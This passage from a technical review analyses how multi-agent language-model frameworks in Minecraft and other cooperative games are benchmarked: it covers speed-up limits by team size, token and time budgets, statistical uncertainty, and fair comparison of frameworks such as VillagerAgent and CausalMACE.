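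Calculating the share separately for each agent makes the result more useful. Suppose three agents take nine actions each, of which 8, 3 and 1 contribute. The team's CCE is again 44.4%, but the individual shares are 89%, 33% and 11%, so someone improving the framework would know which two agents to look at first.

### Measures of the process

CCE works backwards from a success, so it cannot explain a failure. *EmCoop* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of COOP², uses measures that apply to any run. The measures cover what agents do between game steps and whether each joint action meets its requirements.

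| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Decision time | Time agents spend reasoning or dealing with messages |
| Waiting time | Time agents with a finished plan spend waiting for others |
| Messages | The number sent, in total and by each agent |
| Plan changes | How often agents interrupt, resume or replace a plan |
| Plan coherence | How well the agents' plans agree |
| Unmet requirements | Whether an attempt lacked agents, tools, timing, position or an earlier step |

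The later version turns the last of these into a number. For each attempt $e$ at a joint task and each requirement $c$, the shortfall is

$$v_c(e) = 1 - \min\{s_c(e),\, 1\}$$

where $s_c(e)$ measures how far the team satisfied the requirement. Suppose a rock takes three agents to break and only two come, so that $s_c = 2/3$. The shortfall in participation is one third. If all three come but only one has a pickaxe, participation has no shortfall, while the shortfall in tools is two thirds. Both attempts would add nothing to a completion rate, but they call for different remedies.

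Yang and colleagues tested teams of two and three agents, using GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, in the multi-agent version of Crafter and in a game where agents push heavy blocks together. Their results show why process measures shouldn't be used to grade teams. Teams with a leader usually had the most coherent plans, but with three agents this was partly because the leader often gave several workers the same job. Agents that could not communicate had the most stable plans and the lowest decision overhead because no messages interrupted them.

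These measures are best for finding the cause of a poor result. A team that keeps arriving at rocks with too few agents needs better recruitment, while one that always brings enough agents but has them strike at different moments needs better timing.

### A minimum set to report

Most of the problems above arise when researchers combine several quantities and publish only the combined score. If they also published the separate quantities, readers could calculate either kind of efficiency and judge whether the work was divided too unevenly.

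| Report | Details to include |
|---|---|
| Success and completion | The number of runs, how many fully succeeded, and the average completion rate |
| Time | Wall-clock time and agent-minutes, along with the time limit |
| Model use | The number of calls, and the total tokens in prompts and in generated text |
| Each agent's work | Working time, waiting time and contributions, listed by agent |
| Joint actions | How many the team attempted, how many succeeded, and which requirements the others failed to meet |

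The first three rows are enough for a basic comparison of two frameworks on the same tasks. The other two help explain why one framework did better. Measures like CCE are worth adding if researchers can afford to have a model judge the logs and if they report successful runs separately. Researchers should also publish the scoring code because, as the printed balance formulas show, an equation in a paper can easily differ from the calculation behind its results.

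## Testing how results change with the number of agents

A larger team can be faster than a single agent, just as fast, or worse. Three agents could in principle do in 20 minutes what takes one agent an hour, but some subtasks have to wait for others, and each extra agent brings more messages, longer prompts and more competition for the same blocks.

### The limit set by the task

Let $W$ be the total work, meaning the time one agent would need for all the subtasks. Let $L$ be the length of the longest chain in which each subtask depends on the one before. A team of $n$ equally able agents needs at least

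$$T_n \ge \max\left(L,\; \frac{W}{n}\right)$$

Suppose a task requires a total working time of $W$, and it includes a chain of subtasks that must be done in order and take $L$ in total. A team of $n$ agents needs at least $W/n$ to finish, even if every agent works the whole time, and at least $L$, because the subtasks in the chain cannot overlap. If $T_n$ is the time $n$ agents take to finish, the speed-up is $S_n = T_1/T_n$ and the speed-up per agent is $S_n/n$.

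Suppose a building takes 60 minutes of work and its longest chain takes 20 minutes.

| Agents | Work divided by agents | Shortest possible time | Speed-up | Speed-up per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 min | 60 min | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 30 min | 30 min | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 20 min | 20 min | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 15 min | 20 min | 3 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 10 min | 20 min | 3 | 0.5 |

The fourth agent cannot help, because the chain still takes 20 minutes. No team can achieve a speed-up above $W/L$, which is 3 here.

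A real team may not reach the shortest possible time, since it can start the wrong subtasks first. If no agent ever stands idle while a subtask is ready, the time is still at most

$$T_n \le \frac{W}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)L$$

This holds because an agent is idle only when the others are already working on every ready subtask. While that is the case, the longest remaining chain is getting shorter, so agents can be idle during at most $L$ minutes in total. The worst case is 33 minutes with three agents and 30 with four. A fourth agent can therefore help a team that orders its work badly, but not one that orders it perfectly.

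Neither formula includes the time agents spend coordinating. If each agent after the first added two minutes of planning and messages, the best times would be 32 minutes for two agents, 24 for three and 26 for four, so adding the fourth agent would slow the team down.

### One agent or three on collection tasks

Li and colleagues compared one agent with three on eight tasks in which agents collect or make a set of items. They ran each task ten times per team size, each time in a new random world. The times below are averages in minutes.

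| Items to obtain | One agent | Three agents | Speed-up | Speed-up per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond armour | 28.3 | 13.7 | 2.07 | 0.69 |
| Minecart and rails | 37.8 | 22.0 | 1.72 | 0.57 |
| Storage containers | 16.7 | 10.0 | 1.67 | 0.56 |
| Compass, clock and map | 39.4 | 25.3 | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| Building materials | 22.6 | 15.8 | 1.43 | 0.48 |
| Three kinds of meat | 8.0 | 6.6 | 1.21 | 0.40 |
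| Redstone devices | 13.1 | 11.0 | 1.19 | 0.40 |
| Iron tools | 8.5 | 7.8 | 1.09 | 0.36 |

The team was faster on average on every task, but never close to three times as fast. Times varied so much between runs that the small gains on iron tools, redstone devices and meat could easily be due to chance, but the gain on diamond armour is far too large to be explained that way.

Li and colleagues attribute the missing speed-up mainly to chains of dependent steps and to agents competing for space. Their other results allow a rough check of the first explanation. In the recipe-library test described earlier, a single agent took 6.2 minutes to get a diamond from nothing. Each agent in a team needs its own iron pickaxe before it can mine diamonds, so all three repeat that part. The other 22.1 minutes of the armour task can be split three ways, which gives $6.2 + 22.1/3 = 13.6$ minutes, close to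 the measured 13.7. The match is partly luck, since the team's times had a standard deviation of about four minutes, but it suggests that the agents shared the mining well. The work also divides almost evenly, because the four pieces of armour take 24 diamonds, which three agents can split into 9, 8 and 7.

The first iron tool took 4.7 minutes, more than half of the 8.5 minutes a lone agent needed for the whole set. The same calculation predicts that three agents sharing the work perfectly would take 6.0 minutes, saving only 2.5, but the team took 7.8.

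Three agents finished faster than one but used more agent-minutes in total. They used 41 agent-minutes for the armour, compared with 28 for the lone agent, and 23 for the iron tools, compared with 8.5.

### One to eight agents on the same blueprint

In the construction tests mentioned earlier, Dong and colleagues also measured VillagerAgent's efficiency, in completion per minute, at each team size. Every figure below is an average of six runs.

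| Agents | Easy task, completion | Easy task, efficiency | Harder task, completion | Harder task, efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 12.96 | 35% | 1.92 |
| 2 | 100% | 17.75 | 42% | 2.34 |
| 4 | 100% | 17.41 | 47% | 3.28 |
| 8 | 67% | 12.45 | 30% | 2.27 |

The first three teams all finished the easy task, so the ratio of their efficiencies gives an approximate speed-up of 1.37 for two agents and 1.34 for four. The third and fourth agents added no further speed-up, probably because the building was too small to keep four agents busy at once.

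Eight agents did worse than one on both tasks. Dong and colleagues suggest that the agents competed for resources and that the planner worked less well with a longer prompt and a more complicated graph. Too little parallel work cannot alone explain the result, because the spare agents would have stood idle while the others finished as before.

Two details of their setup may have made this worse. The controller had a rule against leaving agents unassigned, so it may have sent some to the building site when they would have been more useful standing still. Dong and colleagues also state that the prompts stayed within 4,000 tokens and the text that followed within 1,024. The model could read 128,000 tokens, so prompt length alone should not have been a problem. But if 1,024 tokens was a cap on the planner's answer, eight subtasks would have had an average of only 128 tokens each for a description,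 milestones and the names of suitable agents. In that case, a larger cap might have raised the score without any change to the framework.

These results cover only two blueprints, and Dong and colleagues do not report how much the six runs varied. The gain from a third agent has better support, because in their main construction tests, which used 100 tasks, completion rose from 36% with two agents to 52% with three. It is less clear where the decline begins. They did not test teams of five, six or seven, so the best size for the harder blueprint could be anything from three to seven.

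### Can better coordination prevent the decline?

Chai and colleagues argue that on a fixed task, more agents may lower each agent's efficiency but should still improve the team's result if coordination and resource allocation are good enough. In theory this is almost certainly true, because a perfect planner can always keep an extra agent out of the way, so the best achievable result never gets worse. It is less clear whether an actual framework comes close to that best result.

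CausalMACE's completion rates do keep rising on the two kinds of task that stay the same for every team size.

| Agents | Construction | Cooking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.6% | 79.1% |
| 3 | 65.5% | 86.0% |
| 6 | 76.0% | 88.8% |

However, adding more agents brings diminishing returns. In construction, the third agent added 8.9 points, while the next three added 3.5 points each on average. In cooking, the third agent added 6.9 points, while the next three added less than one point each.

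These results do not contradict those of Dong and colleagues. VillagerAgent was still improving at four agents but had declined by eight. The largest CausalMACE team in this comparison had six agents, so CausalMACE might also decline at eight. The argument is also hard to refute, because a supporter could blame any drop on poor coordination.

There is some evidence that coordination matters at six agents. CausalMACE's six-agent team scored 52.7% in construction without a subtask graph and with random assignment, which is less than the full framework scored with two agents. But Chai and colleagues did not remove the same parts from a two-agent team, so it is unclear whether coordination matters more in a large team or helps teams of every size about equally.

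The effect on speed is less clear because, as discussed earlier, it is uncertain how CausalMACE measured time. Its construction efficiency was 8.94 with two agents and 8.20 with six. If these are scores per agent-minute and all the agents worked throughout, tripling the team made it about 2.8 times as fast. If they are scores per wall-clock minute, the larger team was slightly slower.

A direct test would run CausalMACE and VillagerAgent on the same blueprints with one, two, four, six, eight and twelve agents, using the same model and base agent. It should also include a version of each framework that is allowed to leave agents idle. If results in that version no longer declined as agents were added, the cause would be unnecessary assignments rather than team size itself.

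### When a larger team changes the task

Adding an agent often changes more than the number of workers.

| Test | What stays fixed | What grows with the team |
|---|---|---|
| VillagerBench construction | The blueprint | Only the agents |
| VillagerBench escape rooms | The goal of getting out | The demands of the puzzles |
| TickingCollabBench shelters | The need to survive | The blocks required, and the number who must survive |
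| Boss fights | The boss's health | Weapons, armour and total health |

The escape rooms adjust to the number of agents, and Chai and colleagues point out that they get harder as the team grows. VillagerAgent's completion rate fell from 73.3% with two agents to 69.8% with three, and CausalMACE's fell from 77.1% with two to 69.3% with six. Because the larger teams faced harder rooms, these declines don't show that adding a third agent to a room built for two would lower the completion rate.

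Yi and colleagues found that success tended to fall with team size in their shelter task but rose in mining and boss fights, where more agents mine or attack faster. In the shelter task, a feasible map must offer at least $(H+1) \times N$ suitable blocks, where $H$ is the height of the flood and $N$ the number of agents. This minimum per agent stays the same as the team grows, but the team succeeds only if everyone survives. If each agent independently had a 95% chance of surviving, a team of four would succeed 81% of the time and a team of eight only 66%. Each map comes with its own team of two to eight agents, so the comparison probably mixes the effect of team size with differences between maps.

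The sharp drop White and colleagues found between two and five agents, described earlier, has a similar complication. They kept the work per agent constant, so the larger teams had more to do in total.

Larger teams can also bring more resources. Li and colleagues had teams of 3 to 20 agents fight three bosses, with 12 attempts for each combination of team size and boss. The table gives success rates and the average time to defeat the dragon.

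| Agents | Elder Guardian | Wither | Ender Dragon | Time to defeat the dragon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.3% | 41.7% | 0% | no victories |
| 5 | 100% | 75.0% | 41.7% | 6.5 min |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 91.7% | 5.2 min |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.9 min |

Every agent started with the same diamond armour, bow and supplies, so 20 agents had four times the equipment and health of five, but they defeated the dragon only 2.2 times as fast. The larger teams clearly won more often, but they might have done so without any coordination, because more agents were shooting. A fairer test of cooperation would give every team the same total number of arrows and the same total health, divided among its agents.

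### Costs that grow with the team

If every agent sends one message to every other agent, a team of $n$ agents has to read $n(n-1)$ messages, which is 2 for two agents and 56 for eight. Yi and colleagues saw this kind of growth with distributed planning, where messages and model calls increased rapidly with team size. Runs often came close to the 40-minute simulation limit, even though the game paused while the models were working.

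Larger teams also lead to longer prompts. Li and colleagues let each agent read as many recent chat messages as there are agents in the team, and measured a single planning step for teams of 5 to 50. The number of tokens in the prompt rose in proportion to team size, while the response time levelled off. They conclude that the total resources needed grow roughly linearly, but this describes one step by one agent. Larger teams also have more agents taking such steps, so the total for the whole team rises faster. If a prompt has 1,000 tokens plus 50 for each message, five agents would read 6,250 tokens per round and 50 agents would read 175,000, which is 28 times as many tokens for ten times as many agents.

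Li and colleagues tested this by varying the number of chat messages in the prompt. Their test shows that the model still answers quickly, but it doesn't show that 50 agents would make good decisions together.

Some models also fail to use an extra agent. In *TeamCraft*, Long, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model on Minecraft demonstrations with two or three agents, then tested it with four. When the model controlled the whole team, it often gave the fourth agent no work. This is especially harmful in the building tasks, where each agent holds different blocks and the structure requires blocks from every agent.

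Long and colleagues also measured how often agents duplicated each other's actions. When each agent decided for itself, without messages, the share of conflicting actions rose from 13% in the ordinary tests to 24% with four agents. Under central control, it was 1% in both cases. That figure probably makes central control look better than it was, because an agent with no work cannot duplicate another's actions. These agents learned from examples, so the result may not apply to frameworks that give written instructions to a general-purpose model. It still suggests testing a framework on team sizes its designers did not use during development.

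### One agent and a team on the same budget

A team usually makes more model calls than a single agent, so it may do better for that reason alone. In MECoBench, Liu and colleagues partly controlled for this by giving every team the same 60 steps in total on the parallel tasks, so a lone agent could take all 60 while five agents had 12 each. The limit applies to actions, not tokens, and the tasks involve moving household objects rather than playing Minecraft.

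The table shows success rates for two models on 96 tasks.

| Agents | Steps each | Qwen3-VL 32B, messages | Qwen3-VL 32B, none | Qwen3-VL 8B, messages | Qwen3-VL 8B, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 58.3% | 58.3% | 35.4% | 35.4% |
| 2 | 30 | 80.2% | 58.3% | 45.8% | 27.1% |
| 3 | 20 | 83.3% | 50.0% | 52.1% | 39.6% |
| 4 | 15 | 84.4% | 46.9% | 46.9% | 32.3% |
| 5 | 12 | 74.0% | not tested | 45.8% | not tested |

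When agents could exchange messages, both models did better in a team than alone, but their results declined as the team grew further. One reason for the decline is that agents reached for the same object. The rate of duplicate grabs reached 57.4% in teams of five using the 32B model. When several agents grab an object at once, the simulator picks one agent at random to get it, and the others lose one of the twelve steps that each agent has in a team of five.

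A team can beat one agent with the same number of actions. Each agent can carry only two objects at a time, so a second agent doubles what the team can carry, and it may also start closer to some of the objects. With the 32B model, a second agent helped only when the two could communicate; without communication, two agents succeeded exactly as often as one.

The best team size is less certain than the curve suggests, because the 32B model's results for teams of two, three and four differ by at most four tasks. Liu and colleagues also report 75.0% in another table for what appears to be the same two-agent setting, five tasks fewer than the 80.2% above. Larger teams may be more useful when there are more objects to carry. On tasks with seven objects, one agent succeeded 38.5% of the time and four succeeded 75.0%, but each figure comes from only about a dozen tasks.

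The 32B model is also an unusually favourable example. Liu and colleagues compared one agent with two for 15 models, and this one gained the most, at 21.9 points. Ten models improved, two stayed the same and three got worse, with an average gain of 3.6 points. Some of the stronger models changed little. GPT-5.4 rose from 85.4% to 89.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 80.2% to 77.1%. A larger version of InternVL lost 11 points, partly because its agents often grabbed the same objects.

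Adding an agent can save a lot of time even if it changes success only slightly. Two GPT-5.4 agents had at most 30 rounds, while the lone agent had 60. If a round takes equally long in both cases, the team did at least as well in half the time.

The comparison favours the team because messages use extra tokens. Two Qwen3-VL 32B agents used 4,682 tokens per step with messages and 3,018 without. If a lone agent uses about as many tokens as a team member that sends no messages, the same token budget would allow it roughly 93 steps instead of 60. Extra steps would help an agent that had run out of time but not one that was stuck, so it is hard to guess how much of the 21.9-point gain would remain. Writing a message also gives the model another chance to think before it acts. A good control would be a lone agent that writes itself a note before each action.

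How much time or how many tokens a lone agent should get depends on the purpose of the comparison. Suppose three agents work for ten minutes and use 300,000 tokens. If the lava arrives in ten minutes, the lone agent should also get ten minutes. To test whether the team wastes effort, it should get 30 minutes, the same total working time as the team. To compare costs, it should get 300,000 tokens. If failure does no harm and the world can be reset, it could use those tokens for several attempts. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time would succeed at least once in three independent attempts 78% of the time, so a team that used as many tokens as those three attempts would have to beat 78%.

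## Comparing published frameworks fairly

Comparing two frameworks raises the same problem as comparing one agent with a team, because a higher score may come from extra agents or a better model. The main table in Chai and colleagues' paper on CausalMACE compares frameworks that differ in both team size and model. Completion on cooking tasks is 29.75% for AgentVerse and 88.75% for CausalMACE, but AgentVerse used two agents and CausalMACE used six.

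| Framework | Agents | Cooking | Construction | Escape rooms | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentVerse | 2 | 29.75% | no score | no score | no score |
| VillagerAgent | 2 | 73.75% | 36.45% | 73.29% | 56.90% |
| VillagerAgent | 3 | 85.26% | 52.17% | 69.78% | 68.82% |
| CausalMACE | 2 | 79.10% | 56.59% | 77.08% | 68.76% |
| CausalMACE | 3 | 86.00% | 65.45% | 72.28% | 75.38% |
| CausalMACE | 6 | 88.75% | 76.04% | 69.25% | 81.09% |

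The last column gives the average score across all three kinds of task, weighted by the number of tasks of each kind. The original table lists AgentVerse's cooking score in the same column as these averages, so this table omits it from that column.

### The lead at equal team sizes

Both frameworks have scores for two and three agents. CausalMACE leads every time, by the following number of percentage points.

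| Tasks | Lead with two agents | Lead with three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5.35 | 0.74 |
| Construction | 20.14 | 13.28 |
| Escape rooms | 3.79 | 2.50 |
| All tasks | 11.86 | 6.56 |

Construction accounts for about three quarters of the overall lead with two agents and nine tenths with three. In cooking, three-agent teams did almost equally well with either framework.

CausalMACE's best score is 12.27 points higher than VillagerAgent's, but CausalMACE used six agents and VillagerAgent used three. With three agents each, the difference is 6.56 points. The other 5.71 points come from giving CausalMACE three more agents, and VillagerAgent has no score for a team of six on these tasks.

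CausalMACE with two agents averages 68.76% over all tasks, almost the same as VillagerAgent with three (68.82%). Using one agent fewer counts in CausalMACE's favour, although its two agents scored 4.4 points higher than VillagerAgent's three in construction and 6.2 points lower in cooking.

Chai and colleagues claim an average improvement of 12% on cooperative tasks. This is a gain of 12 percentage points, or 21% relative to VillagerAgent's score. The figure matches the two-agent comparison, so the claim does not depend on extra agents.

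They go further in their caption, claiming improvements in all settings at equal team size. However, VillagerAgent's three-agent team has the higher cooking efficiency (21.90 compared with 13.92), so the main text's claim of improvements in most settings is more accurate. As discussed earlier, the efficiency scores may not have the same units.

The reported averages over all tasks also match exact calculations only if there were 22 escape rooms, but Dong and colleagues tested 25. The difference barely affects the averages, but if CausalMACE attempted only 22 rooms, the two frameworks' escape scores are based on slightly different sets of puzzles.

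### A different model in the older rows

Chai and colleagues state that they used GPT-4o for the methods based on language models. Yet all 19 scores for completion, view hit rate, contribution and efficiency in the table's AgentVerse and VillagerAgent rows are identical to those that Dong and colleagues published in 2024. A new run would almost certainly have changed at least some of them, so these rows very probably show results from GPT-4-1106-preview, an earlier model. Dong and colleagues also set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero, while Chai and colleagues used the default.

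VillagerAgent's own results show how much a change of model can matter. The table gives completion rates for two agents using the same framework.

| Underlying model | Cooking | Construction | Escape rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 26.05% | 8.12% | 69.20% |
| GLM-4 | 46.84% | 23.16% | 68.17% |
| GPT-4-1106-preview | 73.75% | 36.45% | 73.29% |

VillagerAgent scored lower in cooking with Gemini Pro than AgentVerse did with GPT-4. Someone who compared only those two results would conclude AgentVerse was the better framework.

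*Orak* (2025), a benchmark of language-model agents in video games, found similarly large effects with a single Minecraft agent. GPT-4o scored 71 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 46, each with a spread of 7 points. When the researchers kept GPT-4o but changed the software around it, the score ranged from 0 to 71. Changing either the model or the base agent could therefore produce a difference as large as CausalMACE's lead.

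None of these results compares GPT-4-1106-preview with GPT-4o on VillagerBench, so the newer model may explain anywhere from a little to most of CausalMACE's 20-point lead in construction. Running VillagerAgent again with GPT-4o would show how much.

### AgentVerse with a different base agent

The AgentVerse row comes from the adapted version described earlier. Dong and colleagues ran it only on cooking and used their own base agent in place of Voyager. Chen and colleagues published no Minecraft scores, so there is no original result to compare it with.

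Using one base agent for both frameworks was sensible, because otherwise a stronger base agent could make up for weaker planning. But AgentVerse relied on Voyager to split each assignment into smaller steps and reuse programs that had worked before. A broad assignment such as "collect the ingredients for a cake" might suit Voyager better than a base agent that stops after two minutes.

*Orak*'s results suggest this could matter. Its GPT-4o agent scored 71 when it could store and retrieve successful code, and 50 when it could only plan and learn from failed attempts. The test used a single agent and different tasks, so the difference cannot be used to correct AgentVerse's score.

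VillagerAgent's 44-point lead over the adapted AgentVerse is much too large to be chance, and is good evidence that VillagerAgent's planner worked better with this base agent and model. It is uncertain whether VillagerAgent would also have beaten the AgentVerse that Chen and colleagues built. A fairer test would run both planners with both base agents. If VillagerAgent led with both, the choice of base agent could not explain its lead.

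### One run for each task

Dong and colleagues ran each task once. Chai and colleagues followed their settings, so they probably did the same. Neither group reports how much the scores varied between tasks, so a reader has to assume a value for that variation to judge whether a small lead could be due to chance.

If two frameworks each complete $n$ tasks and their scores have standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

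$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2}{n}}$$

With a standard deviation of 35 points and 100 tasks per framework, the standard error of the difference between two frameworks' mean scores is 4.95 points. A 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction, or 9.7 points. The interval for the 0.74-point lead in cooking therefore runs from about −9 to +10.4 points, so the data are compatible with either framework being clearly better.

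A standard deviation of 35 points is a rather pessimistic assumption for these teams. When the average is 86%, it can hardly be higher, even if every run scores either 0 or 100. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval is still 5.5 points either way, and narrowing it to 0.74 points would take about 5,600 tasks per framework.

The other leads differ in how well they hold up:

- The 5.35-point lead in cooking with two agents is within chance under both assumptions, though only just with a standard deviation of 20.
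- Both leads in construction exceed 9.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.
- Both leads in the escape rooms are far too small to mean much. With 25 rooms and a standard deviation of 35, the interval is 19 points either way.

These calculations treat the two sets of scores as independent. Comparing the frameworks task by task would usually give narrower intervals, because a hard blueprint tends to lower both scores. That comparison requires each framework's score on every task, which researchers could easily publish in a file alongside the paper.

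The tasks are also less varied than their number suggests. Of the 100 cooking tasks, 36 are to make a cake and 64 are to make rabbit stew. A framework that plans the stew badly may repeat the same mistake dozens of times, and even a precise average score is weak evidence of how well a framework would cook other dishes.

### Better comparisons in the same paper

Chai and colleagues also ran tests in which team size stayed the same, including the timed building test with six agents mentioned earlier. CausalMACE took 81.0 seconds for the first structure and 146.4 for the second, while VillagerAgent took 101.1 and 175.7. Dong and colleagues published no results for six agents, so Chai and colleagues must have run VillagerAgent themselves, presumably with GPT-4o.

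CausalMACE was therefore 17% to 20% faster with equal teams and probably the same model. But the table of times does not include completion, and a team that gives up early can also record a short time. The comparison covers only two buildings.

The ablation described earlier is stronger evidence for CausalMACE's planning because it kept the team size and model fixed. But it does not show that CausalMACE's graph and causal check help more than VillagerAgent's graph would with the same model.

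Chai and colleagues also reran Voyager and compared it with a single CausalMACE agent. Both obtained wood and cobblestone every time, but CausalMACE did better on the harder items.

| Item | CausalMACE | Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| Iron ingot | 82.3% | 76.5% |
| Gold ingot | 70.6% | 52.9% |
| Diamond | 41.1% | 29.4% |

The comparison is well designed, because both methods had one agent and Chai and colleagues adapted Voyager to their settings. But all six percentages are consistent with 17 attempts per item. If there were 17 attempts, CausalMACE's leads are one, three and two successes, which could easily be luck. The average lead over all five items is 7 points, which matches the 7% improvement the paper claims for single-agent tasks.

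### VillagerAgent and ProAgent in Overcooked

A game with a fixed number of players prevents one framework from using more agents than another. The comparison of VillagerAgent with ProAgent used the standard Overcooked kitchens, which have two cooks. Dong and colleagues ran VillagerAgent with GPT-4 for 400 game steps per episode and planned five episodes in each kitchen.

Dong and colleagues' scores for ProAgent are identical to those Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) reported in *ProAgent* for the agent as the first of the two players. Zhang and colleagues also reported its scores as the second player, which Dong and colleagues left out.

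| Kitchen | ProAgent as first player | ProAgent as second player | VillagerAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 197.3 | 194.2 | 213.3 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 228.7 | 229.8 | 304.0 |
| Coordination Ring | 175.3 | 183.0 | 226.7 |
| Forced Coordination | 49.7 | 31.0 | 120.0 |
| Counter Circuit | 126.3 | 128.5 | 148.0 |

VillagerAgent has the highest score in every kitchen, but it may have had a different partner from ProAgent. Zhang and colleagues tested ProAgent with unfamiliar teammates, averaging its scores over pairings with agents trained by trial and error using other researchers' methods. ProAgent controlled one cook and could not send messages to the other. If VillagerAgent directed both cooks, as its central planner is designed to do, its task was much easier.

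The difference matters most in Forced Coordination, where a poor partner can ruin the score. ProAgent scored 49.7 there, with a reported error of 33.1, which suggests that its results depended heavily on the partner. Two ProAgent cooks might do much better together, or they might keep waiting for each other.

The underlying model may also have differed, because the ProAgent scores come from the earlier paper. VillagerAgent may have played fewer episodes than planned. Each soup in the standard game earns 20 points, so the average of five episodes must be a multiple of 4. The scores of 213.3 and 226.7 are not multiples of 4, but both fit an average of three episodes.

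VillagerAgent had one advantage regardless of its partner, which was that it used a single set of prompts for all five kitchens, while ProAgent had a separate set for each. To compare the scores fairly, researchers could pair each framework with the same trained partners, then with a copy of itself, and have it play both positions.

### Two teams in one Minecraft match

In *PillagerBench* (Schipper, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), two teams of two agents compete in Minecraft for two minutes. Both teams have the same number of agents and, because the game keeps running while the models think, the same amount of time.

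There are two kinds of match. In Mushroom War, each team harvests mushrooms in its own area and has to clear slime blocks so that more mushrooms can grow. In Dash & Dine, the teams farm and cook food, and each team can score with only three kinds of dish. Teams can also sabotage each other, for example by destroying the other side's crops.

Schipper and colleagues tested their own framework, TactiCrafter, against ten scripted opponents, five for each kind of match. One opponent in each set of five does nothing. TactiCrafter writes a plan for the team, records what causes what in the game, and tries to infer the opponent's tactics. They compared it with a simple baseline that writes the code for both agents in one model call before the match starts. Both systems used GPT-4o.

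| System | Average points | Average points behind the opponent | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TactiCrafter | 13.05 | 1.16 | 0.46 |
| One model call | 11.33 | 2.88 | 0.42 |
| Random actions | 1.33 | 13.66 | 0.15 |

A full test consists of 150 matches, with five consecutive matches against each opponent, repeated three times. TactiCrafter's lead over the simple baseline amounts to about six wins. Even if the matches were independent, the 95% interval for the difference in win rate would extend about 0.11 either way, so this result does not establish that TactiCrafter is better. The matches are not independent, because the systems carry information from one match to the next.

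Comparing frameworks with equal teams and equal time does not control the number of model calls or tokens. TactiCrafter calls the model between matches to update its plan and records, and during matches to write and criticise code. The baseline makes one call per match. If the two perform about equally well, the baseline is a much better choice for someone paying for tokens.

Response time also affects the score. TactiCrafter's calls averaged 5.4 seconds with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 25.5 seconds with o3-mini, so rewriting an agent's code once with o3-mini used more than a fifth of a match. Schipper and colleagues measured these delays but did not equalise them, and TactiCrafter won less often with o3-mini.

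The results of a framework that learns also depend on which opponents it has practised against. After five matches against one opponent, TactiCrafter had a win rate of 0.47 against that opponent and 0.38 against a different one. Researchers comparing such frameworks should give each one the same opponents in the same order, or erase its memory before each test.

The map can also favour one side. In Dash & Dine, the sweet berry bushes are closer to the blue team. This affects TactiCrafter and the baseline equally if both play as red, but two frameworks that play each other should swap sides halfway through.

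Schipper and colleagues did not include AgentVerse, VillagerAgent or CausalMACE, but their benchmark allows two frameworks to play each other directly. A match between VillagerAgent and CausalMACE using the same model would be more informative than comparing their rows in the old table. The match would still test only teams of two, in games where sabotage can decide the result.

### Running the old frameworks again

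Independent reruns matter because researchers usually know their own framework better than the ones they compare it with. They may spend weeks improving its prompts but only an afternoon installing a competing framework.

The VillagerAgent tests by Jian and colleagues, described earlier, come close to an independent rerun. They kept the commands, prompt budget and environment the same with and without their messaging gate. But they also used GPT-4-1106-preview, and they may have copied their standard baseline score from the 2024 paper. Only the baseline score on their custom tasks, without VillagerAgent's usual state sharing, is clearly new.

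Their results are also a poor basis for ranking VillagerAgent against MINDcraft, although both are in one table, because the MINDcraft teams used GPT-4o, a different version of Minecraft and different tasks. Each pair of rows shows only what the gate adds to one framework.

Other researchers have reimplemented ProAgent. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) adapts it to a kitchen game where the cooks make burritos and includes the exact system prompt, so readers can check whether the adapted version still resembles the original. Because the game is new, the scores cannot confirm or correct the earlier ones.

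Rerunning AgentVerse, VillagerAgent and CausalMACE with a current model could produce a different ranking. If the model rarely invented a chest search, AgentVerse would have one fewer problem. If it also planned a stew correctly on the first attempt, the causal check would have little to correct. If all three frameworks complete nearly every task, researchers will also need harder tasks to tell them apart.

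### A procedure for a fair comparison

#### Keep the model, base agent and tasks the same

Every framework should use the same model version, settings, commands and base agent. If a framework depends on its own base agent, as AgentVerse does on Voyager, researchers can test it with both that agent and the shared one. The framework's developers should have a chance to check any changes to it.

The tasks, maps, starting items and scoring code have to stay the same too. *MC-EvoBench* (2026), a Minecraft test of agents that learn from experience, counts any change to the tasks, the programs that check success or the information agents receive as a new version of the benchmark. Scores from different versions should not appear in the same ranking. Under this rule, the custom construction tasks of Jian and colleagues would be a separate benchmark from VillagerBench.

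An agent that does nothing is also a useful baseline. On *MC-EvoBench*, such an agent had an average task score of 1.5%. JARVIS-1, an established Minecraft agent, also scored 1.5% in one version with a planner, but 7.5% without a planner. Readers therefore can't tell from a framework's name alone which version the researchers tested.

#### Test every framework at every team size

A reasonable set of team sizes is one, two, three, four, six and eight agents. Each framework should run at all of them, even if its developers recommend only some.

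The single-agent test separates the benefit of the framework from the benefit of more agents. Chen and colleagues ran it outside Minecraft, on logic puzzles. GPT-4 scored 59.5% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 64.0% as one agent in AgentVerse and 66.5% as a group, so nearly two thirds of the improvement did not require a second agent. VillagerBench's main results include no such test, so they don't show whether a lone GPT-4 agent would have cooked better than AgentVerse's team of two.

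#### Compare agents, tokens and time separately

A framework can win at equal team size and lose at equal cost. In the made-up results below, every run lasts ten minutes.

| Agents | Framework A, completion | Framework A, tokens | Framework B, completion | Framework B, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 400,000 | 64% | 200,000 |
| 4 | 76% | 900,000 | 74% | 400,000 |

A does better than B when both run two agents and when both run four. But with 400,000 tokens, B can run four agents and complete 74%, while A can run only two and complete 70%. A is therefore the better choice when the number of players is limited, and B when the token budget is.

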